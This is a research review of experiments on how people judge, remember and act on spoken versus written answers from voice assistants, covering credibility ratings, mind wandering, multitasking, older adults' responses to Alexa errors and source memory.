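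Some summaries of this research go beyond what the ratings show. Utz writes that people recognised contradictions and misinformation less often in speech, but neither study counted how often people recognised them. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), an announcement of Gaiser's doctoral thesis, users rarely question the answers they get from smart speakers. That may well be true, but the ratings don't show it, because someone can rate an answer 5 out of 7 and still look it up before acting on it. The best direct evidence that listeners catch fewer errors is still Geipel and Keysar's trivia experiment, which counted the distorted questions that people flagged.

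Other kinds of rating can reflect accuracy even less. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska and Spina (2024) showed online workers different versions of written answers from a conversational search system. The workers' satisfaction depended mostly on how diverse a response was, not on whether its facts were correct. A company that monitors its voice assistant only through user satisfaction could therefore miss a rise in factual errors.

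Anderl and colleagues' only evidence about behavior, rather than ratings, came from asking participants at the end of each experiment whether they had looked up any of the information online. About 7% said they had in each experiment (44 of 600 people and 50 of 716), and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. The share who checked didn't differ significantly between the voice, the typed chatbot and the encyclopedia, but with only about 15 such people per format in each experiment, the researchers could have detected only a very large difference. All participants were also taking the survey online, so they could easily open a search engine in another tab.

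## Why a voice can make an answer more believable

The Tübingen experiments did not establish why listeners rated false answers more favorably than readers did. A voice might make everything an assistant says more believable, whether or not it is true, or it might make true and false answers harder to tell apart.

Researchers can separate the two effects if people judge both accurate and inaccurate answers. Suppose a voice adds a points to the average rating of accurate answers and b points to the average rating of inaccurate ones. Then:

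General rise in belief = (a + b) / 2

Loss of discernment = b − a

In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, a was 0.12 and b was 0.33, so both effects come to about 0.2 points. Accurate answers already averaged 5.73 on a scale that ends at 7, so they had less room to rise. This may explain some of the apparent loss of discernment.

Most research on why voices persuade people used only one kind of answer, or measured what people chose rather than what they believed. It is better evidence of why a voice makes people believe answers more in general than of why it makes them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

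### The feeling of talking to someone

One proposed cause is social presence. People usually believe another person's answer to a question and don't ask for sources. According to WordDisk's *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation*, a human-like voice leads people to treat an assistant's answers the same way.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* is the largest test of this idea. In it, 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medicines, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. People who heard a synthetic voice as well as reading the text rated the answers as more accurate and the chatbot as more human-like. But the paper reports no difference in how trustworthy they found the chatbot overall, or in whether they would check its answers elsewhere. The researchers didn't vary the accuracy of the answers, so the experiment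 could detect only a general rise in belief.

People who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted it more, but adding a voice made it seem more human-like without measurably raising trust. Perhaps the two ratings are linked because people who like the technology rate everything about it highly. The voice may also have raised trust by too little to detect. If human-likeness does cause trust, the published coefficients imply that the voice would have raised the odds of a higher trust rating by only about 10 to 20%.

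The chatbot introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". When it said "I", people rated its answers about medicines as more accurate and its answers about careers as less accurate, even though it didn't seem more human-like to them.

Other experiments are harder to explain if human-likeness is the main cause. Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019), in *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, gave 724 people product recommendations as speech, handwriting or typed text. People followed the spoken recommendations more often than the handwritten ones, even though the handwriting seemed more human to them. In two experiments in *I would rather receive a recommendation from a voice assistant* (2024), people were more willing to buy practical products when a voice assistant recommended them than when a salesperson did. If people followed advice because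 it seemed to come from a person, the salesperson should have been more persuasive.

These experiments measured choices and purchase intentions rather than belief, so human-likeness may still affect whether people believe an answer. Anderl and colleagues found that people who felt more social presence rated answers as more credible, but this left most of the conversational formats' advantage unexplained.

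Designers can also try to make an assistant seem more human by changing its role or how it speaks. *Believe It or Not?* (Sarigul, Schneider and Utz, 2025) examines how an assistant's social role and its relationship with the user affect its credibility. But changing how an assistant speaks may not change what people think it is. In an experiment described by Penn State Smeal, 252 people used an Amazon Echo to find a dessert recipe. They largely saw Alexa as a robot whether it spoke slowly or quickly, and whether its style was conversational or not.

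### Personality and accent

People might believe a voice more if its personality resembles their own. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and Penn State tested this with 401 people, who heard false information about COVID-19 vaccines from an extroverted or introverted voice. Some chose their voice. Others believed the researchers had matched it to their personality, although the researchers had assigned it at random.

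The results suggested that people believe misinformation less when the voice has a personality like their own, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Of the 108 unvaccinated participants, 41 said after hearing the misinformation that they would get vaccinated, and 25 of those 41 had heard such a voice, according to NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*. The researchers think people listen more carefully to a voice like theirs and therefore notice attempts to persuade them.

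The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. NJIT also reports that half of the unvaccinated people with a matched voice changed their minds. If those are the same 25 people, the rates were 25 out of 50 with a similar voice and 16 out of 58 (28%) with a different one. The 95% range for that difference is about 4 to 40 percentage points. People may also have changed their answer for reasons unrelated to the voice, and the experiment as NJIT describes it had neither accurate answers nor a written version for comparison. The researchers want the result replicated before anyone applies it.

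Research on accents has produced conflicting results. In 2010, Lev-Ari and Keysar found that Americans rated trivia statements as less likely to be true when they heard them in a foreign accent. They attributed this to the accent making the statements harder to understand. In a later experiment, New Zealanders found a New Zealand speaker more credible than a Scottish one. But similar experiments with Swiss French speakers and with Spanish speakers in Barcelona found no effect of accent, and an experiment in which Americans heard British and Southern US voices found none either.

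A 2024 experiment with synthetic voices was unusual in including both accurate and inaccurate answers. Its 199 participants, native speakers of American English, each heard eight answers and rated them from 1 to 100. They rated accurate answers 12.0 points higher for accuracy than inaccurate ones when the voice was American, but only 8.1 points higher when it was British. The change of accent alone reduced the gap by about a third, but this effect barely reached statistical significance and did not appear when participants rated how believable or authentic the answers were. Participants who rarely used voice assistants also rated British-accented answers as more accurate overall, while frequent users did not.

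An unfamiliar accent lowered belief in the 2010 experiment, but here a British accent sometimes raised it. Accents carry social associations and affect how easy speech is to follow, so a company can't assume that an accent will affect all its users the same way.

### Whether clear speech is more believable

When a statement is easy to process, people often take that as a sign that it is true. Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz tested whether this applies to sound quality. They first showed 97 people short videos of conference talks on engineering and physics, one with good sound and one with sound they had deliberately made worse. Gersema (2018) reports in *The quality of audio influences whether you believe what you hear* that when a talk was hard to hear, people thought less of it and found the speaker less intelligent and the research less important. Newman and Schwarz found the same pattern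 in a second experiment, in which 99 people listened to radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist.

These experiments compared good audio with bad audio, so they can't show that speech is more believable than writing. Anderl and colleagues' participants even found Alexa harder to understand than a typed chatbot, which should have made Alexa's answers less credible if ease of processing increases belief. But the results do suggest that a clear voice is more believable than a distorted one. If so, a clear voice would probably make false answers more believable as well as true ones, because the sound quality is the same for both.

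*Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2025) reports six large, preregistered experiments in which shoppers relied more on mental shortcuts when information was hard to process. Someone who struggles to follow an assistant on a bad phone line might therefore rely on the company's name instead of examining the answer. Song and Schwarz's earlier work on fonts raised the opposite possibility, that harder processing makes people more careful.

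### Difficulty comparing what was said

Speech may make people's judgements less discerning because it is hard to compare details without being able to look back at them. Kurt Munz and Vicki Morwitz tested this in a series of studies with more than 4,000 people. They started from the idea that some information means little on its own. For example, a shopper may not realise that 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they learn that another has only 10,000.

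In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes a study in which people learned whether the ingredients of a multivitamin met or missed recommended levels. Readers reacted strongly in both directions, while listeners' ratings stayed closer to the middle. In another study, a shop had run out of a person's usual snack bars and offered larger ones with better nutrition and reviews. Listeners were less likely than readers to accept the better bars. In a related test, listeners found the information easier to use when the offer made the comparison explicit, for example by saying that the new product had 10 more grams of protein.

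Listeners underrated the good product and overrated the bad one, so they were worse at telling the two apart but not more believing overall. Gaiser and Utz's listeners, by contrast, rated accurate answers at least as highly as readers did. Difficulty with comparisons could explain why the gap between ratings of true and false answers shrank in their experiments, but something else must have kept the overall ratings up.

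Listening may make some details harder to remember than others. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) reports eleven studies in which people who shopped by voice tended to buy more expensive versions of a product. In one, 234 students chose between a basic and a luxury box of chocolates. The luxury box was chosen by 51.5% of those who heard about the boxes from Alexa and 35.0% of those who read a web page. Listeners then answered an average of 1.35 questions about the prices correctly, compared with 2.47 for readers, but the two groups scored the same on questions about flavours. If this holds for other spoken answers, listeners may be more likely to miss a wrong figure than a wrong description.

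A separate study compared a voice assistant with a typed chatbot that used the same script. Among 218 students, 51.9% paid for faster delivery with the voice assistant, compared with 23.8% with the chatbot and 23.2% with a web page. Conversation alone apparently made no difference here. Park and colleagues also found the effect when people heard the options and typed their choice, but not when they read the options and spoke their choice. The effect seems to come from listening rather than speaking.

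But transience can't be the whole explanation, because the effect disappeared with a human voice, and a person's words are gone as quickly as a machine's. When 115 people ordered headphones, 62.9% of those using a voice assistant paid for faster delivery, compared with 39.5% of those who heard a person read the same script over an audio call. The figure was 35.7% when the researchers warned that this person was a trainee who might communicate poorly. Park and colleagues think people find voice assistants rigid and brace for misunderstandings, which leaves less attention for the prices. The groups had only about 38 people each, though a further study with 191 people gave similar results.

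These results also suggest that social presence didn't cause the more expensive choices, since a real person should provide more of it than Alexa. They don't rule out that social presence makes an answer more believable, because nobody in these studies had to judge whether a statement was true.

### Following spoken advice

People seem more willing to act on a recommendation when they hear it than when they read it. Mariadassou and colleagues had 396 people choose among three products, one of which was recommended, in various categories. People followed spoken recommendations more often than written ones, whether the voice was human or Google's automated one. The same happened when 778 people chose between two word games and then had to complete the one they chose, so the effect isn't limited to hypothetical purchases.

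The research eventually grew to five experiments with 6,103 people. Part of the team's explanation is that spoken messages vanish, which makes people feel they should decide quickly. Reese (2023) calls this a sense of urgency. Munz and Morwitz's earlier paper, *Not-so Easy Listening*, covers fifteen experiments on voice shopping and offers a different explanation. Listeners found it harder to tell the options apart, so they chose the recommended one more often. But they also put off choosing more often, which doesn't fit well with the urgency explanation.

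People may be more likely to follow spoken advice without believing it more. In another of their experiments, Mariadassou and colleagues gave 592 people news headlines about bad events in different places. Those who heard the headlines found the places less appealing as holiday destinations than those who read them, but the two groups believed the headlines equally. An assistant's false claim could therefore influence a listener's actions more than a reader's, even if both found it equally credible.

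### Why new technologies sound less risky

Geipel and colleagues' experiments on new technologies show how speech can change a judgement without any false statement. Participants rated how risky and how beneficial each technology seemed on a nine-point scale. The technologies included plastic bottles made with nanotechnology and vaccines delivered on strips. The third experiment added nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food as familiar technologies.

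| Experiment | Risk, heard | Risk, read | Benefit, heard | Benefit, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.21 | 5.57 | 7.58 | 7.19 |
| Second | 5.48 | 5.82 | 7.51 | 7.32 |
| Third, new technologies | 5.79 | 6.37 | 7.07 | 6.67 |
| Third, familiar technologies | 7.28 | 7.31 | 7.35 | 7.37 |

Listeners rated the benefits of new technologies above the risks by 0.5 to 1.0 points more than readers did. For familiar technologies, it made no difference whether people listened or read.

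Geipel and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because listening produces more positive feelings, which people use as a guide when they have no settled opinion. In the second experiment, the difference between listeners and readers almost vanished after adjusting for these feelings, and in the third it fell by more than half. A general rise in belief doesn't explain the pattern well, because listeners heard about the disadvantages too. If speech had simply made every sentence more convincing, the new technologies should have seemed riskier as well as more beneficial.

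That evidence is less direct than it looks, because the researchers measured feelings by asking how good or bad, and how favourable, people found each technology, which is close to asking about its risks and benefits again. Listeners may instead have paid less attention and taken in the advantages more easily than the disadvantages. They reported feeling less involved than readers, but they weren't consistently worse at recognising the facts, so the experiments can't settle the question.

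The participants heard recordings of human speakers and saw a photograph of the speaker. If an assistant's voice has the same effect, someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine could form too favourable a view of it even when every sentence is correct. They might then have little suspicion of a false reassurance about the risks, because it would fit that view.

### When conversation makes people more suspicious

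Conversation can also make people more critical. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked 1,811 people to consider a restaurant in Los Angeles, where restaurants receive hygiene grades. Some saw a Yelp page with the grade missing. Others heard a recorded phone call in which a customer asked for the grade and the host replied, "I'm not prepared to share that information."

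People who heard the call were much less willing to eat there, and more likely to remember later that the grade was missing. They were even less willing when the host paused before refusing. A written page has no obvious equivalent of that pause. Showing people the Yelp page along with the call weakened the effect of the refusal.

In their third experiment, with 801 people, the researchers used the same sentence in both formats, because a spoken refusal could seem more suspicious than a blank space on a page. People considered hiring a dog walker who had "not enabled the customer references feature". They were again less likely to hire him, and more likely to remember the missing reference, when they heard about it from Google Assistant than when they read it on a screen. One reason may be that listeners hear every sentence in turn and can't skip a line as readers can.

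Even without sound, screenshots of a typed chat with Google Assistant made people more suspicious than the Yelp page did in the second experiment, which had 905 participants. The spoken version had a somewhat larger effect. Gurney and colleagues argue that conversation leads people to ask why the other party chose to leave something out.

This seems to conflict with Gaiser and Utz's finding that listeners didn't mind when an answer named no source, probably because Gurney and colleagues' participants heard about the gap, while nobody told Gaiser and Utz's listeners that a source was missing. Listeners also aren't told when an assistant leaves out advice to see a doctor. An assistant could make use of people's suspicion by saying aloud what it doesn't know or hasn't checked.

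When the restaurant in the first experiment did give its grade, people who heard the call reacted more strongly to the grade than those who saw the page, giving higher ratings for an A and lower ones for a C. This complicates the idea that speech blunts judgement, but it may not contradict Munz and Morwitz's results, because a hygiene grade of C is easy to interpret on its own, unlike the amount of protein in a snack bar. The effect didn't recur in the second experiment, which used only grades A and B.

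The finding about pauses is harder to apply to current assistants. The researchers tested pauses only with a human host, whose hesitation suggested reluctance. An assistant may pause because it is searching the web or the connection is slow. A listener who takes that pause as a sign of doubt could distrust a correct answer. A system that talks smoothly while it waits gives no such signal, even when the answer is wrong.

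### What more natural voices might change

If a human-like voice and clear sound make answers more believable, people should believe current assistants more readily than they believed Alexa in 2023. A researcher quoted in a London School of Economics article warns that a highly human-sounding voice may foster too much trust. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence that human-likeness makes answers more believable is mixed, and the evidence on clear sound comes from recordings of human speakers.

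People could also become better at judging spoken answers as voices improve. Park and colleagues expect smoother conversation to reduce the mental effort of using a voice assistant, and their participants coped better with a human voice than with a machine's. But in one of their unpublished studies, the effect on spending was larger among people with more experience of voice assistants, so familiarity alone may not solve the problem. Comparing figures is also likely to remain hard even with better voices, because listeners can't look back at spoken words.

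Most likely, people believe spoken answers more overall, while their ability to tell true answers from false ones improves a little or stays the same. Researchers could test this by playing the same accurate and inaccurate answers in an older synthetic voice, a current one and a human one, and giving another group the text. The answers would need to include numbers and comparisons as well as simple facts, because a more natural voice may help people notice some kinds of error but not others.

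## Listening while doing something else

In most of the experiments so far, people only listened or read. But people often talk to an assistant because they are busy with something else, such as cooking or driving, and they may miss more errors than the participants did. Researchers have measured how often listeners' minds wander and how much distracted listeners learn, but apparently not how many false statements people miss when they listen while doing another task.

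A busy listener can let an error pass in three ways. Suppose an assistant gives a cook too low a temperature for chicken just as a pan boils over. The cook may not take in the number, may use it without wondering whether it is right, or may think it sounds low but carry on because checking would mean washing their hands and finding their phone. Someone watching couldn't tell these apart, because each time the cook says nothing and undercooks the chicken.

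### Why busy people choose voice

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Situation Awareness of Conversational Assistants in the Age of LLMs*, asked 16 people to walk around a three-storey university building and check whether rooms were free. At the same time, they had to find information with help from a person on WhatsApp, typing their messages in one session and sending voice messages in another. They were about equally satisfied with both, but tended to prefer voice when they compared the two directly. Several said typing while walking was hard.

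One participant said that voice made it easier to concentrate on the surroundings. That is a good reason to use voice on a busy street, but it also means paying less attention to the conversation. The study shows why people might prefer to ask questions aloud, but not how well they listen to spoken answers, because the helper collected the findings in a shared document.

In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) placed an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker, wherever the residents of 15 homes wanted it. Eight households chose the living room, two the dining room, one a bedroom and one the kitchen, and the other three lived in studio flats. Over four weeks the residents made 2,552 requests, including 414 questions for information. The speaker's location doesn't show what people were doing when they asked, and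 nearly all the residents were retired, so their habits may differ from those of people who use an assistant on the way to work.

Researchers usually try to keep distractions out of their experiments. *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* (Steindorf, Pink and colleagues, 2023), an online study of reading and listening, had participants confirm that they were working without distraction and excluded five who reported serious disturbances, such as a long phone call. Keeping distractions out makes reading and listening easier to compare, but it also removes the conditions in which many people use voice.

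### How often listeners' minds wander

Attention can drift even when people have nothing else to do. D'Mello and Mills conclude in *Mind wandering during reading* that this mind wandering happens often and tends to go with poorer understanding.

*The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander* (Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek, 2013) compared reading with listening among 211 Canadian students. Each student read one passage silently, read another aloud and listened to a third. The passages were about 1,800 words long and came from a popular science book by Bill Bryson, who also narrated the recordings. Up to ten times per passage, students answered an on-screen question about whether their minds had just been wandering. They said yes 51% of the time when listening, 36% when reading silently and about 24% when reading aloud.

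Students also remembered less after listening. On ten true-or-false questions, they scored about 6 or 7 percentage points lower than after silent reading. The real loss was probably larger, because people who don't know the answer to such a question still guess correctly half the time. If students know a share k of the answers and guess the rest, then:

Score = k + (1 − k) / 2

A gap of 6 to 7 points in the scores therefore means a gap of 12 to 14 points in what students knew. That is close to the 15-point difference in mind wandering, but the link can't be as simple as students losing whatever they heard while thinking about something else. Reading aloud reduced mind wandering by about another 12 points compared with silent reading, without clearly improving memory.

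Steindorf and colleagues found a smaller difference when readers and listeners had to go at the same pace. Their 175 participants, mostly native German speakers, read or heard a 33-minute Sherlock Holmes story. Readers saw about 29 words at a time, for as long as the narrator took to say them. The researchers added noise for about half of each group, using a hiss as loud as the narrator for listeners and a speckled pattern behind the text for readers.

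| Experiment | Mind wandering, reading | Mind wandering, listening |
|---|---|---|
| Varao Sousa and colleagues, silent reading at own pace | 35.6% | 50.6% |
| Steindorf and colleagues, text at the narrator's pace | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Steindorf and colleagues, same pace with noise | 21.5% | 27.9% |

The difference between reading and listening in the German study could be due to chance (p = .094). But its 95% range runs from slightly lower odds of mind wandering among listeners to about twice the odds, which includes the difference that Varao Sousa and colleagues found. The difference may have been larger in the Canadian study because many students read faster than Bryson spoke, so listening took longer than reading. Steindorf and colleagues found that minds wandered more as time went on.

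In the German study, when there was no noise, listeners also answered fewer factual questions correctly than readers did (9.1 out of 12, compared with 10.0). The researchers had asked about mind wandering at the points in the story that these questions covered. Adjusting for mind wandering hardly changed the difference, so listeners must have answered some questions wrong for other reasons.

Noise made people's minds wander more and reduced their understanding, whether they were reading or listening. This is evidence against the idea that unclear speech makes people more careful, at least over a long recording. A loud kitchen fan might have a similar effect on someone listening to an assistant.

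These rates may be too high for a typical spoken answer, which often lasts less than half a minute. Someone who has just asked a question probably listens to at least the first sentence. But the rates may also be too low for someone in a kitchen, who has plenty to look at and do, because the listeners in both studies had only a blank screen in front of them.

Showing the words of a spoken answer may help people stay attentive. Kopp and D'Mello (2015), in *The Impact of Modality on Mind Wandering during Comprehension*, report three experiments in which people's minds wandered most when they only listened. In two of them, people who had both audio and text did about as well as those who read at their own pace. Products that display an answer while speaking it could therefore have an advantage, but only for people who are free to look at the screen.

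The closest evidence on missed errors comes from reading. Zhang, Qu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people whose minds were wandering often read on without noticing that the text had turned into gibberish. In another, people whose minds wandered when a detective story revealed important clues were less likely to identify the villain. If readers can miss gibberish, they could easily miss a wrong temperature. Listeners may behave somewhat differently, since spoken nonsense might be harder to ignore than written nonsense.

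### Students who listened in their own time

When people choose how and where to listen, they often do other things at the same time. In a 2010 experiment by Daniel and Woody, students given a podcast scored worse and were significantly less likely to sit down and study than students given a text, according to Oslawski-Lopez and Kordsmeier (2025) in *Examining Engagement, Note-Taking, and Multitasking in Podcast-Based Learning*.

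*Is Listening to a Book the Same Thing as Reading It?* (2019), an essay by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, appears to describe the same experiment. The 22-minute podcast covered a scientific subject. In a written quiz two days later, readers scored 81% and listeners 59%, although both groups had spent about the same amount of time on the material. Del Tufo adds that many listeners reported multitasking, such as clicking around on their computers.

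Multitasking may not explain the whole 22-point gap. At a typical narrator's pace of 160 words a minute, a 22-minute podcast contains about 3,500 words. An average reader would finish that text in about 15 minutes and have seven minutes left to reread the difficult parts. The listeners also had two days to forget what they had heard, so the quiz doesn't measure how much they understood at the time.

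Oslawski-Lopez and Kordsmeier studied multitasking more directly in ten sociology classes at two American universities. Students could listen to an assigned podcast, read its transcript or do both. In 210 questionnaires, 72% of those who only listened said they had done something else at the same time, compared with 59% of those who only read. Overall, students most often texted, used social media or the internet, or did housework, and about one in ten had been driving. About a quarter of listeners said they chose audio because it let them multitask.

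Students who multitasked answered 77% of the related exam questions correctly, compared with 92% of those who didn't. But listeners and readers did about equally well, at 82% and 79%. The two results are compatible, because so many readers multitasked too. Even if multitasking caused the whole difference in exam results, the extra multitasking among listeners would have lowered their average score by only about two points:

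Expected loss = (0.72 − 0.59) × (92 − 77) ≈ 2 points

Multitasking may not have caused the whole difference, since less motivated students might both multitask more and learn less. The difference in multitasking between listeners and readers could also be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that reading protects people from distraction less than one might expect. Students read the transcript while talking to someone or listening to music, and people can do the same while reading an assistant's answer.

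In a doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, *Text Comprehension Across Print and Audio*, Singh (2023) recorded the screens of 130 undergraduates as they read and listened. Singh also noted off-task behaviour such as eating and fidgeting, rather than relying on students to report their own distractions. The students did about equally well in both formats on questions about facts and inferences, but did better on a question about the main idea after reading the text.

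Singh identified three groups of listeners: persistently attentive, inconsistently attentive and inattentive. Readers also fell into three groups, including one Singh named "Distracted Surfers". Attention therefore varied widely within each format, so an average for all listeners may be a poor guide to how many errors a particular person will catch. Singh also recorded the students' screens while they completed an assigned task, which may have kept some of them more attentive than they would otherwise have been.

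### Driving and other second tasks

In *Listening to an Educational Podcast While Driving a Car*, Coens, Senecaut and colleagues (2011) asked people to learn Spanish words from a podcast while driving. Doing both at once harmed their driving but not their learning.

This doesn't mean that drivers can judge what an assistant tells them. The participants may have learned the words by giving the podcast attention that the road needed, and drivers who put the road first might learn less. Learning a Spanish word also doesn't involve deciding whether anything is true. A driver might remember an assistant's wrong answer without considering whether it was right, which would leave them worse off than if they hadn't heard it.

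The effect of a second task probably depends on how much thought that task takes. Willingham told The Wall Street Journal that multitasking reduces a listener's attention unless the other task is truly automatic. By that standard, walking along a familiar street should interfere less with listening than following a new recipe.

People can sometimes recognise a wrong name quickly enough to catch it despite some distraction, since some of Beucler and colleagues' participants rejected questions like the one about Moses while doing a second task. But they were expecting a question and had to respond to it, whereas someone cooking can let an assistant talk without responding.

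### A month of Alexa errors at home

Mahmood and colleagues' study provides the best evidence of how people respond to an assistant's errors in everyday life. It followed 19 people aged 66 to 94 in 15 households. A recorder on each Alexa speaker captured every exchange and the ten seconds after it. The researchers found 632 errors in 2,552 requests, or about one for every four requests.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share that drew a spoken reaction |
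|---|---|---|
| Alexa misunderstood what the person wanted | 204 | 18% |
| Alexa said it couldn't help | 130 | 15% |
| Alexa didn't hear the request | 69 | 4% |
| Alexa heard the request but didn't respond | 57 | 0% |
| The person used the wrong name for Alexa | 49 | 8% |
| Alexa got the person's words wrong | 40 | 20% |
| Other errors | 83 | – |

Nearly all the errors led to a breakdown in the conversation, and residents recognised about 80% of these breakdowns. The researchers counted a breakdown as recognised if the resident reacted aloud or immediately tried to fix the problem. Residents reacted aloud to only 14% of errors, so they mostly showed they had noticed a problem by trying again. The true rate may be higher, because a resident could notice a problem and silently give up.

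But we shouldn't expect people to notice 80% of false answers, because these breakdowns were unusually easy to notice. In about half of the 632 errors, Alexa stayed silent or said it couldn't help. In 69 of 88 failed requests involving reminders, the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing, often with a phrase such as "Thank you" that Alexa didn't recognise as a command. These failures were obvious because the reminder kept ringing.

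Even when Alexa gave an answer, the mistake was often obvious. One man asked about Joe Biden's family and heard about a family of viruses. He told Alexa it had done well at "answering a question I did not ask". He could spot the mistake because he knew what he had asked, even if he knew nothing about viruses or Biden's relatives.

A fluent false answer gives the listener no such help. If Alexa had named the wrong person as Biden's father, the man could have noticed the error only if he knew the right name and thought of it while listening. The study's error types don't include answers that fit the question but are false. Listeners in Geipel and Keysar's trivia experiment missed more than half of the distorted questions, even with nothing else to do.

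Language models may make breakdowns rarer without making false answers easier to notice. Halfway through the study, Mahmood and colleagues gave the residents access to GPT‑3.5 through Alexa. Residents in only four homes tried it, and most of the errors they encountered came from the connection to Alexa. One woman said she was sleeping badly despite taking medicine, and it gave her general tips, such as keeping the bedroom dark. She thanked the assistant for "a lot of good information". The advice was sensible, but she might well have reacted the same way if one of the tips had been wrong.

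Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Mahmood, in which people talked to GPT‑3.5 through an Echo. Over 30% of the conversations contained errors, but fewer than 30% of those broke down. In the home study, 98% of errors led to a breakdown. The two studies counted errors differently, but language models can often work out what someone meant even when the assistant has misheard a word. This makes them much more useful, but their wrong guesses may be harder to notice than an answer about viruses.

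### Noticing a problem but letting it pass

Many of the residents' problems remained unsolved even when they had noticed them. Alexa failed on 176 of the 414 questions for information, and the person's next attempt solved only 36 of these, or about 20%. (The article also gives a figure of 8.7%, but that is the share of all 414 questions, including those that Alexa answered properly the first time.)

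People often had to try several times to solve one problem, so counting each series of attempts once gives 346 problems across all kinds of request. People eventually solved 160 of them, made no further attempt at 108, and gave up on the rest after at least one more try. People may not have noticed some of the 108, and others may not have mattered enough to pursue.

Trying again usually took only one more sentence. Checking a doubtful fact takes more effort, because the person has to find another source and compare it with what the assistant said. Whether that is worth doing depends on the situation. Roughly, a person has good reason to check when:

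Chance the answer is wrong × harm if it is wrong > cost of checking

Suppose an assistant tells someone that a shop closes at eight, and they think there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. A wasted trip would take 40 minutes, so the expected loss is four minutes. At a desk, looking up the closing time takes perhaps 30 seconds and is clearly worthwhile. In a car, finding a place to stop might take five minutes, so a sensible driver would keep going. The driver doubts the answer as much as the person at the desk does, but doesn't check it.

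Busy people may therefore let errors pass even when they listen carefully and have good judgement. An experiment that only counts how often people check would make them look more trusting than they are. But few of Anderl and colleagues' participants looked anything up, even though they could have done so easily.

The home study can't show how often people doubted an answer but carried on. The recorder stopped ten seconds after each exchange, so it would have missed someone who checked an answer after finishing the washing-up. People who put off checking also have to remember what the assistant said and that they doubted it.

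## Remembering what was said and where it came from

Suppose a driver asks a voice assistant how long they have to report a damaged parcel, and it tells them 60 days. That sounds generous, so they decide to check when they get home. To do that, they have to remember the number, the wording (60 days from posting or from delivery?) and the source, since the courier's own website deserves more trust than a forum. Someone who read the answer and left the page open doesn't have to remember any of this. Some products save a transcript, but that only helps if the driver remembers there was something to check.

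In the few experiments that compare listeners with readers, both remember the source of a fact or word about equally well. But when the test comes more than a few seconds later, listeners are more likely than readers to remember words that were not presented. Nearly all of this evidence comes from single words or short facts rather than an AI assistant's answers.

### How people work out where a memory came from

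Source memory is memory of where a piece of information came from, as distinct from what it said. According to *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), memories don't include a label identifying their source, so people infer it from features such as sights and sounds, time and place, emotional tone and any trace of their own thinking. Someone who remembers how a news story sounded but can't recall any pictures will probably decide that they heard it on the radio rather than saw it on television.

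People find it harder to remember where information came from when different sources leave similar memories. An assistant may answer questions about a parcel, a rash and a recipe in the same voice and the same kitchen, so little distinguishes the three memories. Web pages provide more cues because they differ in layout, colours and logos.

People also rely on how familiar something feels. *Remember the Source* describes experiments from 1989 in which people identified words and then judged whether they had read them before, heard them before or never met them. When a word was easy to make out, they tended to think they had met it before in that same format, whether or not they had.

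A listener can also confuse what they heard with what they thought. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) gave 45 native English speakers familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs". Some pairs were complete, and others lacked the second word, which participants had to supply. They said each finished pair aloud or in their heads. A few minutes later, they had to decide whether the second word had been given to them, had come from their own imagination or was new.

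People judged the source of complete pairs about equally well whether they had heard or read them. When they had supplied a word themselves, they judged its source much less well after listening than after reading. Garrison and colleagues attribute this to a word spoken in one's head being more like a heard word than a printed one. In both formats, people more often credited their own words to the experiment than the experiment's words to themselves.

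Someone who silently finishes an assistant's sentence, or draws a conclusion from it, could therefore remember the assistant as having said it. They might later check their own addition instead of the assistant's actual claim. The experiment may exaggerate this risk, because participants had to put every pair into words and ordinary listeners don't.

### The channel, the speaker and the publisher

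People can remember one part of a source and forget the rest. Someone may be sure they heard a claim about vitamin D but not know whether it came from an assistant or a podcast. Or they may remember that the assistant said it but not which website it was quoting. The few experiments that directly compare source memory for heard and read statements are small, and none of those described here tests memory for the original publisher.

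The most relevant study is an undergraduate thesis, Carr (2016), *Effects of Modality of Learning on Information Integration and Source Memory Judgments*. In its first experiment, 28 students learned 56 unfamiliar facts, each presented for about four seconds. They heard some as recordings and read others one word at a time, so they couldn't reread them. The facts came in related pairs, such as that mydriasis means a widening of the pupil and that stress often causes it. After a ten-minute break and a test on combining the facts, the students said how they had learned each one.

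When participants had heard both facts in a pair, they correctly remembered whether they had heard or read them 73% of the time. Their score for pairs they had read was not reliably different. But when they had heard one fact and read the other, they were right only 57 to 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Mixing formats, rather than listening itself, apparently made people forget how they had received a fact. Someone who hears an assistant's answer about a medicine and then reads the leaflet also mixes formats, and may later credit the leaflet with something the assistant said.

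The format also made no reliable difference to how often students combined two facts to infer a third (p = .079). This is somewhat at odds with Clinton-Lisell's finding that people did better on inferential questions after reading than after listening, but Carr's students couldn't look back at the text, and 28 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

In *Differential effects of ongoing EEG beta and theta power on memory formation*, 19 people had to remember which of four pictures had gone with each word they heard or read. They succeeded 17.4% of the time for spoken words and 18.3% for written ones. Both scores are so low that the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

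Over a few seconds, listeners may even remember a source better than readers do. *Short-Term Source Amnesia Does Not Persist in Auditory Modality* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examined people's memory for the source of something they had just encountered. People often failed to report the source of things they had seen, but this failure disappeared when sound was involved, so any disadvantage for listeners probably develops later.

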